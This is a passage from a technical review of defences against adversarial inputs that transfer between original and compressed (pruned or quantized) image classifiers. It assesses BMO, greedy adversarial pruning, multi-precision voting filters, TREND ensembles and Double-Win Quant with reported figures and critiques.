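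These percentages probably overstate the protection, because the study counts an attack as successful only if the target model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. It counts any other wrong answer as an attack that BMO blocked. This way of counting can make a large difference, as it did in Katzir and Elovici's experiments.

Another reason for caution is that BMO's noise might do much less against an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. If α is 1 and BMO changes the largest tenth of a layer's direction entries, it turns the layer's weights by about 18 degrees. Pruning half the weights turned them about as far in the one-layer example, and untargeted PGD still transferred completely from Hong and colleagues' half-pruned CIFAR-10 model.

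In the paper's main result, BMO blocked 68.7 percent of attacks on average, compared with 22.3 percent for the best competing defence, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points to 97.5 percent. Accuracy that high suggests the result comes from tests on handwritten digits. BMO blocked fewer attacks on harder images. Against AutoPGD, it blocked 62 to 90 percent on digits, 35 to 61 percent on CIFAR-10 and 39 to 62 percent on ImageNet, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. The paper gives the attack budget for this test as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another, so these figures are hard to compare with those from other studies.

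The study also tested BMO on quantized models, but only at 16 bits, where rounding errors are tiny. At α = 0.5, BMO blocked 55.3 percent of attacks on the quantized model and 58.3 percent on the full-precision one. Even at 8 bits, rounding errors are normally much smaller than BMO's noise, so the defence should still work.

An attacker can weaken BMO by collecting copies from many devices. The noise in each copy is independent, so averaging the weights of 100 copies would cut the noise to about a tenth and leave something close to the original model. *Mind Your Boundaries* allows for this by giving its strongest attacker the original model. In that test, the hardest for BMO so far, more than half of the attacks succeeded even at α = 1.0. BMO also reduces accuracy and requires the vendor to deliver a different file to every user, whereas apps normally ship the same file to everyone.

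### Protecting the compressed model from the original

Greedy adversarial pruning (GAP) works in the opposite direction from similarity-unpairing by protecting a compressed model against inputs crafted on the original. This is useful for a vendor that builds its product on a public model. In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) craft PGD inputs on the full model and compute the gradient of the loss on those inputs with respect to each weight. They then remove the weights with the largest positive gradients and fine-tune the rest for 40 epochs.

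A positive gradient means that increasing the weight would raise the model's loss on the adversarial inputs. But removing the weight lowers the loss only if the weight is positive. If the gradient is 2, setting a weight of 0.5 to zero lowers the loss by about 1, but setting a weight of −0.5 to zero raises it by about 1. GAP ranks the two weights equally, so its score is only a rough guide to which weights cause the mistakes.

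O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested GAP on four CIFAR-10 networks that they shrank by factors of 2 to 32. They crafted adversarial inputs on the original networks using PGD with a budget of 8/255. When they ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned models were nearly as accurate on these inputs as on clean images, at every level of pruning. When they ranked weights within each layer, most of the pruned networks failed to learn the task. Rounding the pruned models to 8 bits barely changed transfer.

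Random pruning also gave strong protection at low levels of compression. This suggests that GAP's protection comes partly from changing the network a lot and then retraining it, not just from finding the weights responsible for adversarial mistakes. Ordinary pruning keeps the most important weights, so it leaves the model closer to the original.

The test also used adversarial versions of images the networks had seen unperturbed in training, so GAP might protect less well on new images. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues describe the result as higher accuracy on a known set of adversarial inputs.

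GAP reduces accuracy slightly more than ordinary pruning does. It failed its hardest test, a direct PGD attack on the pruned model, so an attacker who extracts that model can still fool it. The study didn't test whether inputs crafted on the pruned model also fool the original, so it is unclear whether GAP helps to protect a server.

### Combining several precisions

If attacks transfer poorly between precisions, a vendor could run a model at several precisions and compare the answers. Bernhard and colleagues built a filter from their full-precision network and the four versions with 1-bit to 4-bit weights and activations. The filter answered only if at least four of the five networks agreed on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. It answered 87 percent of clean inputs on both datasets, and those answers were 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent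 accurate on SVHN.

The filter worked much better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. An adversarial input counted as harmless if the filter rejected it or classified it correctly. Of the BIM, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA inputs crafted on the full-precision network, at least 80 percent were harmless on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, 44 percent were harmless for BIM, 60 percent for Carlini-Wagner and 41 percent for SPSA. The 1-bit CIFAR-10 network by itself did better than the filter against all three attacks, although it was less accurate on clean images.

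Someone who extracted a low-bit model could also get past the CIFAR-10 filter. Only 38 percent of the BIM inputs crafted on the 2-bit network were harmless. The filter would probably do even worse with copies rounded from a single model, because it needs networks that make different mistakes. The differences in how the five networks were trained may have contributed more to their different mistakes than their precisions did.

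Running the filter on the device also defeats the purpose of compression, because storing each weight at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 32 bits takes 42 bits, about a third more than the full-precision network alone. The filter makes more sense on a server, where the main drawbacks are that it runs five networks and refuses 13 percent of ordinary inputs. The hardest tests used inputs crafted on one of the five networks at a time. Bernhard and colleagues say the defence is useless against an attacker who knows the details of its implementation.

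#### Attacking every member at once

*TREND* proposes choosing a group of networks so that attacks transfer poorly between them, then taking a majority vote. It reports that a carefully chosen group is more robust than a single network, and it also tests the group against an attack aimed at all the members together.

The obvious way to attack a group of networks is to add up their gradients, but one very large gradient can dominate the sum. If two networks have gradients of (100, 0) and (0, 1), the sum points almost exactly along the first, so the attack barely affects the second network. *TREND* calls this gradient domination. It can make a group look more robust than it is, much as gradient masking does for a single network. *TREND*'s own attack, average gradient direction (A-GD), averages the gradients' directions instead, so larger gradients don't get more weight. The paper reports that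 A-GD beats earlier attacks on groups of networks.

The first-order account suggests that a joint attack could succeed even against very different networks. If five networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average of those gradients has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them. The attacker would then need a perturbation about 2.2 times as large to fool all five as easily as one, and a smaller one to win a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 should usually allow that. This estimate ignores curvature, and an attack on Bernhard and colleagues' filter would be harder because it would have to make the networks agree on the same wrong answer. The vendor has to run every network in the group on every input.

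#### Changing precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* uses one network instead of several and picks its precision at random for each run, so the attacker doesn't know which precision the model will use for the next input. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes a chip for this kind of switching.

An attacker can target the whole range of precisions by averaging gradients over them. Yang and colleagues' quantization aware attack (QAA) does something similar by switching precision while it crafts an input. The defence therefore has to prevent a single input from fooling the network at most of its precisions. This may be difficult at low precisions on ordinary networks, since inputs crafted on Yang and colleagues' 2-bit ResNet-34 nearly always fooled the 3-bit to 5-bit versions. *Double-Win Quant* trains its network differently, so that result doesn't apply to it directly.

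Guesmi and colleagues' patches usually succeeded against *Double-Win Quant*, even though the researchers had not adapted them to its random switching between precision settings. The defence also gives up some of the savings from compression, because the device has to store weights at the highest precision it might use. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues similarly say that random pruning and quantization during use do little to make a network more efficient.
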